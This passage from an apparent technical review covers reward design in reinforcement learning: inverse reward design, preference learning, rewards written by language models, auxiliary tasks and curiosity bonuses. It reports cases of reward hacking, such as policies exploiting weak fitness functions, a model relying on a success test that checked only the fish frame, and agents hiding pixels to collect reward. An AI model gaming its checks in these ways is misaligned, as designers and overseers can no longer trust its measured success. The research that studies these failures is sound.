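The true return in training is what the behaviour produced by the written reward earns, on average, under the true reward. The constant β represents how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one. Rewards that would have led to the same behaviour in training get about the same probability, including ones the designer never considered.

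"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a grid where a robot had to reach a target, preferably over dirt instead of grass. The training map had no lava and the written reward ignored it, but 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through the lava. A robot using the paper's method considered many possible values for lava, since none of them would have changed its behaviour on the training map. It then planned for the worst of these values at each step and mostly went around the lava.

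In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training but conflicting readings for lava, and the robot headed for a target that both sensors identified. The flipped brick presents the same problem, because a reward for the height of the top face and a reward for the height of the bottom face would both have passed any test in which the brick stayed upright. A robot that planned for both possible rewards would have reason to lift the brick without turning it over.

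This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. The method has to solve many planning problems to compute the probabilities, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it only on small grids, with weighted sums of features as rewards. It did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because a weighted sum of the raw features cannot exactly reproduce the classifier's labels. In their model, a designer's mistakes are random, but most participants in the gridworld study shared one systematic habit. Five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layout, where the method would have treated the designer's choice as good evidence.

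### Choosing between clips

People can also leave the numbers to a learning procedure. Christiano and colleagues, who had people choose between pairs of short clips, fitted a reward network to the choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. If the sums are 3 and 2, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices. The person judges a stretch of behaviour, and the procedure divides the credit among its moments, which is the step that participants in the gridworld study so often got wrong.

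Their best-known example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and found the resulting movement less elegant. This is a single skill judged by eye, but the method is most useful for skills like this, which a person can recognise when done well but may not be able to define.

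The comparisons have to continue during training because the policy keeps reaching behaviour that nobody has judged yet. They also cover only what the judges can see. For example, the simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object.

### Rewards written by a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the designer's trial and error. They gave the language model GPT-4 a one-sentence or longer description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what it can measure, without any existing reward. One search then goes as follows:

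1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
2. The system trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A separate formula, the fitness function, scores each trained policy on the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score, and a record of how each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the five-round search five times, training up to 400 policies. They instructed GPT-4 to check the record of the separate terms and to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changed during training. Without this record, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

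In one example from the paper, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first draft of the code added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which encouraged the hand to keep its fingers away. A revision fixed this by replacing the distance d with exp(−10·d), which is highest when a finger touches the object. Another revision added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

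Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human reward on 24 tasks, so the 83% includes ties. To calculate the 52%, they scored Eureka on each task using a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on the fitness function and 1 is the human reward's result. They limited scores to between 0 and 3 so that a few very large gains would not dominate the average.

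The comparison favours Eureka because the system chose among hundreds of rewards using the same fitness function that was later used to compare its rewards with the human ones. The human designers had tuned their rewards too, but not necessarily against that function. However, the humans also had an advantage, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their rewards.

Even with a good reward, a policy sometimes had to be trained in stages. To make a simulated hand spin a pen, Ma and colleagues first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained it further on the spinning sequence. A policy trained on the sequence from the start, with the same reward, could not complete a single cycle.

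Later systems varied the loop in many ways, but few of the variations made a clear difference. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) compared six published methods with matched training budgets on four groups of simulated tasks. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four groups, but most other differences were within the margin of error. Of the 30 design choices it tested, four clearly helped, including keeping the best checkpoint from training and giving the language model a summary of the feedback. Improvements shrank in later rounds of the search, probably because the models mostly adjusted coefficients and rarely changed a reward's structure.

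Rewards written by language models also go wrong in familiar ways. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases. A reward for folding a chair encouraged the robot to unfold it, and a search for a picking reward produced pushing instead. A four-legged robot trained with a Eureka reward developed only in simulation did not walk at all on real ground.

### What the loop counts as success

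Eureka needs a program, called a fitness function, that can score any trained policy. The benchmarks supplied one for each of its 29 tasks, but designers of a new task would have to write their own. A fitness function can be much simpler than a training reward because it only has to rank finished policies, not guide learning step by step. For opening a cabinet, it checks whether the door has moved far enough. Some fitness functions, however, leave out most of the task. In the kettle task, two robot hands should pour water into a bucket, but the function only checks whether the spout is within 0.05 simulator length units of the bucket, so a policy could pass without pouring anything.

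For the humanoid, the fitness function is forward progress. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic feedback with a person's comments. After one attempt the humanoid moved in squat jumps, and the person asked for running instead. The final policy was somewhat slower than the one from the automatic search, and so scored lower, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred its gait.

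*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds video feedback to the reward-design loop. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, scores each subtask from clips of each trained policy, and describes what went wrong. The researchers compared this system, RDA, with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own shaped rewards. They measured success with the benchmarks' tests and used GPT-4.1 to rate videos for how well the behaviour followed the instruction.

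| Tasks | Source of the reward | Success | Rated match with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Human | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Human | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the tabletop tasks, a policy that succeeded usually did so in the intended way. On the humanoid tasks, a policy could succeed and still get a low rating for how it did so. The humanoid was told to stand behind a package and push it to a target, but when trained on Eureka's reward it threw the package there. Early in RDA's search, the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso and reached full success with a rating of only 0.30. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and rewrote the reward so that the package's forward motion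 counted only in proportion to the contact of whichever hand touched it less. After further rounds, the rating reached 0.68.

A language model from the same company supplied both the feedback and the final ratings, so the two may share blind spots, and Lee and colleagues did not check the ratings against people's. This is a concern because ratings can diverge from benchmark scores. In a study by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, two of the researchers rated clips of trained policies, and their ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on one set of arm tasks but at only 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Some important things, such as force, are hard to see on video. In a task where a robot arm scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

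The benchmark scores also had problems. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers wrote two programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much. The fault therefore lies in the benchmark's reward, and searching harder for a policy or a training reward would not remove it. Only two people, both among the researchers, rated the policies, but hopping backwards is plainly not what the benchmark's designers meant by walking.

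Newer language models can also write the success test. In a version of Eureka that *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses for comparison, GPT-6 Astra builds the simulated task and its evaluator before writing the reward. This removes the need for an existing benchmark, but if the model misinterprets the task, the reward and the test can contain the same mistake. Li and colleagues describe systems that guard against this by separating the roles. In one system, a separate agent tries to break each new simulation with legal robot actions. It found a real defect in about three quarters of 25 simulations. The success tests in that system must use the simulation's physical state, not a video judge's opinion. In a task that required filleting a fish, a model relied on the test checking only the position of the fish's frame, so it put the uncut fish in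 the pan and received no reward.

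## Tests of unsupervised auxiliary tasks

Auxiliary tasks give an agent something else to learn from when rewards are rare. Researchers first tested the idea on a large scale in video games, then on simulated and real robot arms.

### The UNREAL agent

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an agent that learns from the images on the screen. One part of its network turns each frame into a list of features, and a second part, which has a memory, combines these with features from earlier frames. The agent uses the result to compute a policy and an estimate of the remaining return. A policy gradient algorithm called A3C trains both on the task reward. The same network has further outputs, each trained on its own auxiliary task.

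The first is pixel control. A 20-by-20 grid divides the central part of the image into cells of 4 by 4 pixels. Each cell has its own reward, the average change in its pixels since the previous frame. For each cell, the network learns by Q-learning how much change each action would eventually cause. The agent never acts on these estimates, but learning them helps because it changes layers that the policy also uses. To estimate which action will most change the top left corner, the network has to represent what is there and how turning or walking would move it across the view.

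Feature control has the same form as pixel control, but it rewards the agent for activating units in its own network instead of changing the image. Jaderberg and colleagues tried it on only one level, where it helped, and left it out of the final agent.

In reward prediction, the network uses three successive frames to predict whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Because rewards are rare, the researchers drew half of the training examples from moments just before a non-zero reward. This sampling does not bias the policy directly, since the predictor only shapes the shared features. The last addition, value replay, uses steps from the agent's recent past to retrain its estimate of the remaining return.

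Training minimises a single sum:

L = L_A3C + λ_VR·L_VR + λ_PC·ΣL_PC + λ_RP·L_RP

L_A3C is the original agent's loss. The other terms measure the errors in value replay, pixel control (summed over the cells) and reward prediction, each weighted by its own λ. Only L_A3C trains the output that chooses actions, and it trains that output to maximize the task reward, so the auxiliary tasks cannot correct a badly specified reward.

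Reward prediction and value replay also learn from the task reward, so a wrong reward would tune the shared features to the wrong events. Pixel control is the only auxiliary task in the final agent that does not use the task reward. Feature control's objective also omits it, but training on the task reward helps shape the units that the agent learns to activate.

### Results in mazes and Atari games

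Labyrinth is a set of 3D game levels in which the agent collects fruit, finds its way through mazes or tags opponents. Over 13 levels, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C alone. The median was 92% for UNREAL and 45% for A3C. UNREAL needed about a tenth as many steps to match A3C's best result. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL averaged 880% of the human score, but its median was 250%, so a few games with very high scores account for much of the average. The learning curves average the three best runs from a search over training settings, which makes both agents look better than they typically were. UNREAL also did better across the whole range of settings, so choosing the best runs does not explain its lead.

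Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with two simpler tasks on three of the maze levels. Learning to control changes in the image worked better than predicting them, which worked better than reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than A3C with no auxiliary task. They suspect that reconstruction put too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the image, since the objects that give rewards are rarely in view.

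All these tests used games with a short list of possible actions, 17 in Labyrinth and 3 to 18 in Atari. UNREAL's pixel control needs such a list because it estimates a value for every action in every cell. A humanoid with 17 joints, each limited to three torques, would have about 129 million possible actions. The weight on pixel control also had to be tuned to the images. The search covered 0.01 to 0.1 for Labyrinth but 0.0001 to 0.01 for Atari, because pixel changes differ so much from one Atari game to another.

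### Auxiliary policies that collect data

Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Playing*, applied auxiliary tasks to robot arms with Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X). Unlike UNREAL's auxiliary policies, those in SAC-X take turns controlling the robot. Each reward, such as one for touching something or moving a block, has its own policy, and a scheduler chooses which policy runs next. In simulation, the scheduler chose one policy for each half of an 18-second episode. For example, a policy for moving a block might leave the hand beside it, and the stacking policy could then start from there.

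All the policies share one store of experience, which records a reward for every task at every step. If the moving policy happens to drop one block onto another, the stacking policy can learn from it. *What, not how* (2020), which applies SAC-X to an insertion task, points out that this sharing assumes the designer can compute each auxiliary reward for any state and action.

Riedmiller and colleagues tested two schedulers. SAC-U picks policies at random, while SAC-Q records the task reward that followed each choice over the last 50 episodes and favours the choices that were followed by more reward. The main test was to stack one block on another with a simulated nine-jointed Jaco arm, with a task reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise. The agent learned the task in all five runs with each scheduler. SAC-U needed about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, or 900 hours of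 simulated time in total, and SAC-Q was faster. DDPG, a standard algorithm, never learned the task when trained on the sparse reward alone.

Another version trained the same auxiliary policies but always let the stacking policy control the arm, and it learned late and unreliably. Since the rewards and shared layers were the same, SAC-X probably helped in this task mainly through the experience its auxiliary policies collected, and less through better features. In *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, McLeod, Lo and colleagues (2022) went further by removing the task reward and letting the agent choose actions that improve its auxiliary predictions, which amounts to a curiosity reward.

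The same auxiliary rewards also worked when a banana-shaped object replaced the upper block, and when the arm had to learn to stack two blocks in either order. In the hardest test, the arm had to open a box and put two blocks inside. SAC-Q learned to do this, but SAC-U learned to put in only one block.

On a real Jaco arm, SAC-Q learned to lift a block in about 1,200 episodes, or 10 hours, and then succeeded in all of about 50 test trials. It also learned to bring the block to set locations, sometimes by dragging it or pushing it with one finger. But Riedmiller and colleagues had made the problem easier by reducing the nine joint commands to four, three for the hand's movement and one for the fingers. They also added a reward that rises as the hand approaches the block. The lifting reward itself grew with the height of the block's lowest point, up to 7.5 centimetres, so turning the block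 over would have earned nothing. Both are shaping rewards, so the perfect score is not evidence that SAC-X can learn from a sparse reward on a real arm.

### Rewards from raw sensors

Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, kept the scheduling of SAC-X but replaced its auxiliary rewards with simpler ones. They first reduce a sensor reading to a single number z with a known range. One kind of reward is for bringing z close to a target value ẑ, usually its minimum or maximum:

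r = 1 − |z − ẑ| / (z_max − z_min)

The other is for moving z in one direction:

r = ±(z_now − z_before) / (z_max − z_min)

A touch sensor or joint angle gives a single number. For a camera, the method keeps only the pixels within a chosen colour range and uses their average horizontal and vertical positions as two values of z. Suppose the image is 60 pixels wide and a red block moves 3 pixels to the right. The policy for moving red to the right receives a reward of 0.05, and the one for moving it to the left receives −0.05.

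The negative reward is essential because it makes the rewards for a movement and its reversal add up to zero. When Hertweck and colleagues removed it, the agent moved the gripper back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block, and collected reward each time the average position moved the right way. The agent that rode a bicycle in circles exploited the same flaw.

Using these rewards and camera images, a simulated Sawyer arm learned to lift a block after about 4,000 episodes on each of 64 simulated arms. It did not learn at all from the sparse task reward alone. It learned faster with a conventional shaped reward for reaching and grasping, but that reward required the block's exact position, which a real robot would have to estimate. Stacking took about 20,000 episodes per arm.

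The method also worked on a real Sawyer arm, with the following training times:

| Task on the real arm | Auxiliary rewards | Episodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 4 from cameras, 2 from touch | about 9,000 | about 6 days |
| Swing up a ball and catch it in a cup | 4 from cameras | about 4,000 | about 3 days |

Hertweck and colleagues describe the final lifting as reliable, but they report learning curves rather than a success rate over separate trials. Learning to lift took 6 days in their experiment, compared with 10 hours with SAC-X's shaped rewards. The arms and grippers also differed, so the gap can't all be attributed to using less task knowledge, but it suggests that using less can slow learning considerably. Even with simple auxiliary rewards, success still had to be measured, which in the ball task required a motion-capture system to detect a catch.

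### How much the designer still has to know

In robotics, "auxiliary reward" often means ordinary shaping rather than a signal independent of the task. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) uses the term for collision penalties and rewards for partial progress, and warns that a penalty that teaches caution early on can become counterproductive later. It uses a second agent to adjust the weights as the robot improves.

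The table compares what each set of auxiliary signals takes from the designer.

| Signal | Uses the task reward | Other knowledge built in |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel control | No | Camera view and grid |
| Feature control | Indirectly, through the features | Choice of network layer |
| Reward prediction and value replay | Yes | None |
| SAC-X in simulation | No | Which objects matter, where they are and how they should relate |
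| Sensor rewards, one colour | No | Camera view and the object's colour |
| Sensor rewards, many colours | No | Camera view |

The SAC-X rewards contain the most task knowledge. The agent receives one of them when one block is above another and within 10 centimetres of it, which is almost the finished stack. For the box task, Riedmiller and colleagues added a similar reward for holding each block close above the box. Still, the 13 basic rewards served several stacking tasks without changes, so the knowledge is more about moving objects on a table than about any single goal.

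Hertweck and colleagues showed that a robot arm can learn to stack blocks without rewards for the relation between two blocks. It took about seven times as many simulated episodes as SAC-U had needed, although the inputs also changed from object positions to raw images. Their rewards also contain task knowledge, because they usually chose the colour range to match the block. To avoid this, they summed the rewards over many colours, and the arm learned to lift blocks whose colour changed from episode to episode. However, when too much of the background had the block's colour, the agent hid pixels with its arm and did not learn to handle the block. In the real-world lifting task, two of the auxiliary rewards came from the touch sensor, and the task reward required the same sensor to be on while the gripper was 15 centimetres up, so one auxiliary policy was learning half of the task.

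Designers might accept some dependence on the task if it improves the learned features. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (2023) notes the argument that reward prediction produces better features than other auxiliary tasks because it is tied to what the agent has to achieve. But until the agent finds its first reward, it can only learn to predict a reward of zero.

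### Recent auxiliary losses in continuous control

Much of the recent work has returned to UNREAL's design, in which auxiliary tasks serve only to train shared layers. The usual tasks are reconstructing the observation and predicting the features that the network will compute a few steps later (self-prediction). Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used predictive objectives of this kind in an agent called MR.Q. With a single set of hyperparameters, it was competitive with specialised algorithms on several benchmarks. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that MR.Q uses its predictions only to train features, not to plan ahead.

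Not every method transfers across benchmarks with fixed settings. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) gives reconstruction a weight of 0.1 on simulated bodies and 1.0 on Atari games, and self-prediction a weight of 5 on simulated bodies and 2 on Atari games. The loss formulas include nothing specific to a task, but their weights were chosen for each benchmark.

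Reconstruction has done better in continuous control than in UNREAL's mazes. According to the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), it greatly improved learning efficiency for bodies controlled from camera images in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks. It can also help when the agent receives joint readings instead of images. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces a learning algorithm of that name, reports these average returns on the standard locomotion bodies:

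| Body | No auxiliary task | Reconstruction | Reconstruction and a multi-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,745 | 7,871 | 7,813 |
| Humanoid | 9,258 | 9,938 | 10,392 |
| Half Cheetah | 16,597 | 16,742 | 16,444 |
| Hopper | 1,700 | 2,856 | 2,412 |
| Walker | 4,653 | 6,077 | 5,853 |

Reconstruction clearly helped the hopper and the ant but made almost no difference to the half cheetah. The second auxiliary task helped the humanoid but did not change the overall average.

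In other studies, the effect of self-prediction ranged from slight to decisive. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) tested its algorithm on 31 locomotion and manipulation tasks and found that self-prediction had little impact, though it mattered more when each update used fewer samples. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), agents without a self-prediction loss struggled on every task with a simulated dog and failed completely with a humanoid. Agents also failed with the humanoid when the self-prediction loss alone trained their model of the environment. They needed a second loss that ties the model to the expected return and so to the task reward.

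In *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, Miller, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots that could feel contact but had no camera. The robots had to find a ball, bounce one, or rotate two in the palm of a hand. Two auxiliary losses, self-prediction and reconstruction of the touch readings, beat ordinary training on all three tasks. With self-prediction, the robot averaged 79 bounces in ten seconds instead of 69. With both self-prediction and a larger store of past experience, it rotated the balls 17 times instead of 5.

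The other two losses were less dependable. Self-prediction combined with prediction of future touch was the best of the four for finding the ball and the worst for bouncing it. In the rotation task, reconstructing the joint readings along with touch did much worse than reconstructing touch alone. Miller and colleagues tuned the settings separately for every combination of task and method and did not test on a physical robot.

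*GenPA* (2026) found a similar conflict in robot policies built on image generators. Training the policies to estimate depth raised average success on a robustness test from 79.5% to 82.3%. A second visual target also helped by itself, but combining the two gave a lower score than either alone.

Auxiliary losses may also fail to help on tasks that the agent cannot already solve, because a loss that only shapes features cannot provide a success that the agent has never experienced. *TwinJEPA* (2026) adds two auxiliary losses to a goal-reaching agent, and the agent's average over four groups of maze tasks with a simulated ant rose only from 50.1% to 52.4%. No group got worse on average, but some individual tasks did, and there was no evidence that the losses helped the agent solve tasks it had failed without them.

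*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) shows that an auxiliary loss can help or hurt depending on what it measures. The study trained models for planning a robot's movements and tested them on 2,000 stacking trials. Training a model to track only the hand helped most when the object had to move less than 4 centimetres, but significantly lowered success when it had to move more than 13. Tracking only the object improved success for moves between 4 and 13 centimetres, but lowered it when the object hardly had to move. Models trained to track both improved on the short moves and did no worse on the long ones.

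## Tests of curiosity rewards

Unlike an auxiliary loss, a curiosity reward gives the agent a reason to explore even if it never succeeds at the task. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two versions in 1991. One rewards the agent when its model predicts the next observation badly. The other rewards it when the model's predictions improve, so an event stops producing reward once the model has learned it or can learn nothing more from it. Rewarding improvement seems safer but is harder to compute. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that there was no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and they built on prediction error instead.

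### Prediction error in learned features

An agent that predicts raw camera images can keep earning reward by watching leaves move in a breeze, because its model will never predict the position of every leaf. Pathak and colleagues therefore wanted features that cover what the agent controls and what can affect it, and leave out everything else. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) learns such features by working backwards. A network receives the observations before and after a step, turns them into features φ, and has to name the action the agent took:

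â_t = g(φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+1}))

The leaves carry no information about the action, so representing them doesn't help the network. Another network, the forward model, predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The agent's reward is the squared error of this prediction, times a constant the designer sets. All the networks train together, so the forward model's error falls where the agent has been, while the policy learns to go where the error is still large.

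The features ICM learns may leave out too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted them to include things that could affect the agent, such as a vehicle with another driver. But training a network only to recognise the agent's own actions does little to make it represent that vehicle. They tested ICM only in two video games, VizDoom with four actions and Super Mario Bros. with 14, so the paper contains no evidence on continuous control.

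### Information gain

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, rewarded learning instead of error, and designed their method for continuous control. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the parameters Θ of its model, which represents its current belief about how the environment works. The entropy H of this distribution measures how uncertain the belief is. The agent should choose actions that reduce the entropy as much as possible:

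H(Θ | past, a_t) − H(Θ | past, a_t, s_{t+1})

Averaged over the possible next states, this reduction equals the average KL divergence between the new belief and the old one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are the same. VIME computes it after each step and adds it to the task reward r with a weight η:

r′ = r + η·KL(new belief ‖ old belief)

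Nobody can compute the exact probability distribution over the weights of a neural network of useful size, so VIME approximates it with a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. After each observation, it estimates how far a single update would move these numbers.

VIME then divides the result by a typical recent value. If the agent learns about equally little from every step, this ratio settles near a constant rather than zero. Houthooft and colleagues expect the differences between steps to vanish once the model is fully trained. Equal bonuses don't favor any behavior when every episode has the same length, but if a fall ends the episode, they would act as a survival bonus.

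### A coin toss under both rewards

Suppose an agent can toss a fair coin at every step, and its model has to predict the result, coded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time, so the squared error is always 0.25.

To calculate information gain, we assume the agent starts out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. The KL divergence after the first toss is then ln 2 − ½, or 0.193. For the later rows of the table, we assume that half of the earlier tosses came up heads.

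| Tosses already seen | Squared prediction error on the next toss | Information gain from the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |

After n tosses of the coin, the information gain from another toss is roughly 1/(2n). With a light switch that always works, both rewards would soon fall close to zero. So once the agent has learned everything else, the reward for prediction error still encourages it to keep tossing the coin, while the reward for information gain gives it almost no reason to.

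ICM's features solve only part of this problem. They can ignore a coin that someone else tosses, because the result carries no information about the agent's action. But when the agent tosses the coin itself, the network can use a change from heads to tails to infer which action the agent took, so training encourages it to represent the coin.

### Sparse rewards for simulated bodies

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three tasks with sparse rewards. In MountainCar, the car received a reward of 1 for escaping the valley. In CartPoleSwingup, a cart had to swing up a hanging pole and received 1 when the pole was within about 37 degrees of upright. The Half Cheetah received 1 when it was more than five units from the start. They trained the agents with TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

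The researchers compared VIME with two alternatives, using ten seeds for each. VIME reached the goal in most cases. One alternative only added random noise to the actions and almost never reached the goal in any task. The other used the prediction error of VIME's own model as a bonus and also did poorly. This second comparison is more informative because both bonuses came from the same kind of model. But the tasks had no deliberate source of noise, so the coin-toss argument alone doesn't explain the difference.

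VIME also usually helped when the reward was already well shaped. It helped two algorithms that tend to settle early on poor behaviour to avoid local optima in MountainCar and in balancing a double pendulum. It was redundant for balancing a single pole, where following the task reward already leads to the best behaviour. Adding random noise to the rewards did not help, so the benefit came from what VIME rewarded and not just from a less predictable reward.

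Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *EMI*, later compared several exploration methods on the same sparse Half Cheetah task and on SwimmerGather, where a two-link swimmer has to collect some objects and avoid others. EMI learns features for both states and actions so that adding them approximately predicts the next state:

φ(s′) ≈ φ(s) + ψ(a)

Another network learns the part that simple addition can't explain, and the remaining squared error is the reward. The table shows average task rewards.

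| Method | What earns the bonus | Sparse Half Cheetah | SwimmerGather |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMI | Prediction error in its own features | 218.1 | 0.438 |
| EX2 | States that a classifier easily tells apart from earlier ones | 153.7 | 0.200 |
| VIME | Information gain | 98.0 | 0.196 |
| Random network distillation | Error in copying a fixed random network | 3.4 | 0 |
| ICM | Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 1.4 | 0 |
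| TRPO alone | No bonus | 0 | 0 |

EMI and ICM both reward prediction error, but their scores on Half Cheetah differ by a factor of more than 100. The features may therefore matter as much as whether a method rewards prediction error or information gain. When Kim and colleagues removed the part of EMI's training that makes its features informative about actions and next states, the features collapsed and the cheetah earned no reward.

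The comparison has several weaknesses. Kim and colleagues used only five seeds for each method they ran, and they took VIME's scores from its own paper. ICM was built for discrete actions and random network distillation for Atari games, so their low scores may partly reflect a lack of tuning for these bodies. The successes are also modest in absolute terms. If the cheetah receives 1 for every step beyond the line, the one trained with EMI spent a little under half of a 500-step episode there. If the swimmer in SwimmerGather receives 1 for each good object and loses 1 for each bad one, even the best swimmer had a net gain of less than one object per episode.

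### Training on curiosity alone

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as the only reward. The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two mazes and two simulations from Roboschool, a set of physics tasks. Agents using inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, though they never received the score as a reward.

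Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players towards new things, so seeking novelty often raises the score. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks creates less familiar patterns and also earns points. But in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity did worse than random play. The Atari results are weak evidence about robots, because nobody has arranged an ordinary room so that seeking novelty helps a robot with its task.

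The Roboschool tests are closer to continuous control, but Burda and colleagues simplified them by replacing the continuous actions with a fixed set of choices. In the juggling task, the agent controlled a paddle on a court with two balls. The paddle could move in two dimensions with five settings each, giving 25 possible actions. The agent learned to intercept and hit balls that entered its area, which the researchers measured roughly by counting bounces.

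The other body was a four-legged ant with eight joints, controlled from camera images. Burda and colleagues report that "walking-like" behaviour emerged and support this with a video. They did not report a distance because the standard measure counts progress along a track, while the curious ant could go in any direction. They could have measured the distance from the starting point or the length of the path instead. Without such a number, it is hard to tell how well the ant walked or to compare it with an ant trained to walk.

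Burda and colleagues also hid the end of each episode from the agents, because it can reveal the task. The curiosity reward is prediction error, which is never negative, so an agent loses future reward whenever an episode ends, just as the humanoid loses its survival bonus. In Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. The researchers therefore treated death as an ordinary move back to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so returning there gave them little reward.

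The same problem would arise if a humanoid were trained with a curiosity reward and each episode ended when its torso left the permitted height range. The humanoid could learn to stay upright because of the designer's termination rule, even though the reward formula did not specify a task.

### The noisy television

Like the coin, a television showing random static is always unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction error has a reason to keep watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and Burda and colleagues tested it in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The agent never reached the goal without a curiosity reward, but with one it usually learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning became drastically slower, though some runs still learned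 to reach the goal after much longer training.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, responded by training five forward models with different starting weights and different samples of the data. The reward is the variance of their predictions. If the models initially predict 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for a coin toss, the variance is 0.02. After enough tosses all five predict about 0.5, so the variance is close to zero even though each is still wrong on every toss.

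Another advantage of disagreement is that the agent can compute it before acting, because the formula doesn't use the actual next observation. For short sequences, the policy can therefore follow the slope of the reward directly instead of learning by trial and error. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used this to train a real robot arm to interact with objects. However, the extra models add parameters. In the comparison in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million, ten times as many as ICM's forward model.

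Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. Random network distillation (RND) starts with a neural network f whose random weights never change. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce its output for every observation x the agent meets, and the reward is the remaining error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The correct output depends only on the current observation, so each observation has one right answer for f̂ to learn. With the coin, f̂ only has to learn one output for heads and another for tails, and after that tossing earns no curiosity reward. Static is harder because almost every picture is new, and the error can stay high until f̂ predicts accurately on static it hasn't seen before.

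RND also depends on how the designer scales the observations, because the random network can't adapt to them. Burda and colleagues therefore standardise each input and limit it to between −5 and 5. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, but they did not test RND on continuous control. *HAC Explore* (2021) noted three years later that RND had not been shown to help agents explore over long distances with continuous actions.

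Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses the logarithm of the prediction error, ε. A second network estimates what this value would have been before the model's latest update, and the reward is the difference:

r = expected ε before the update − ε now

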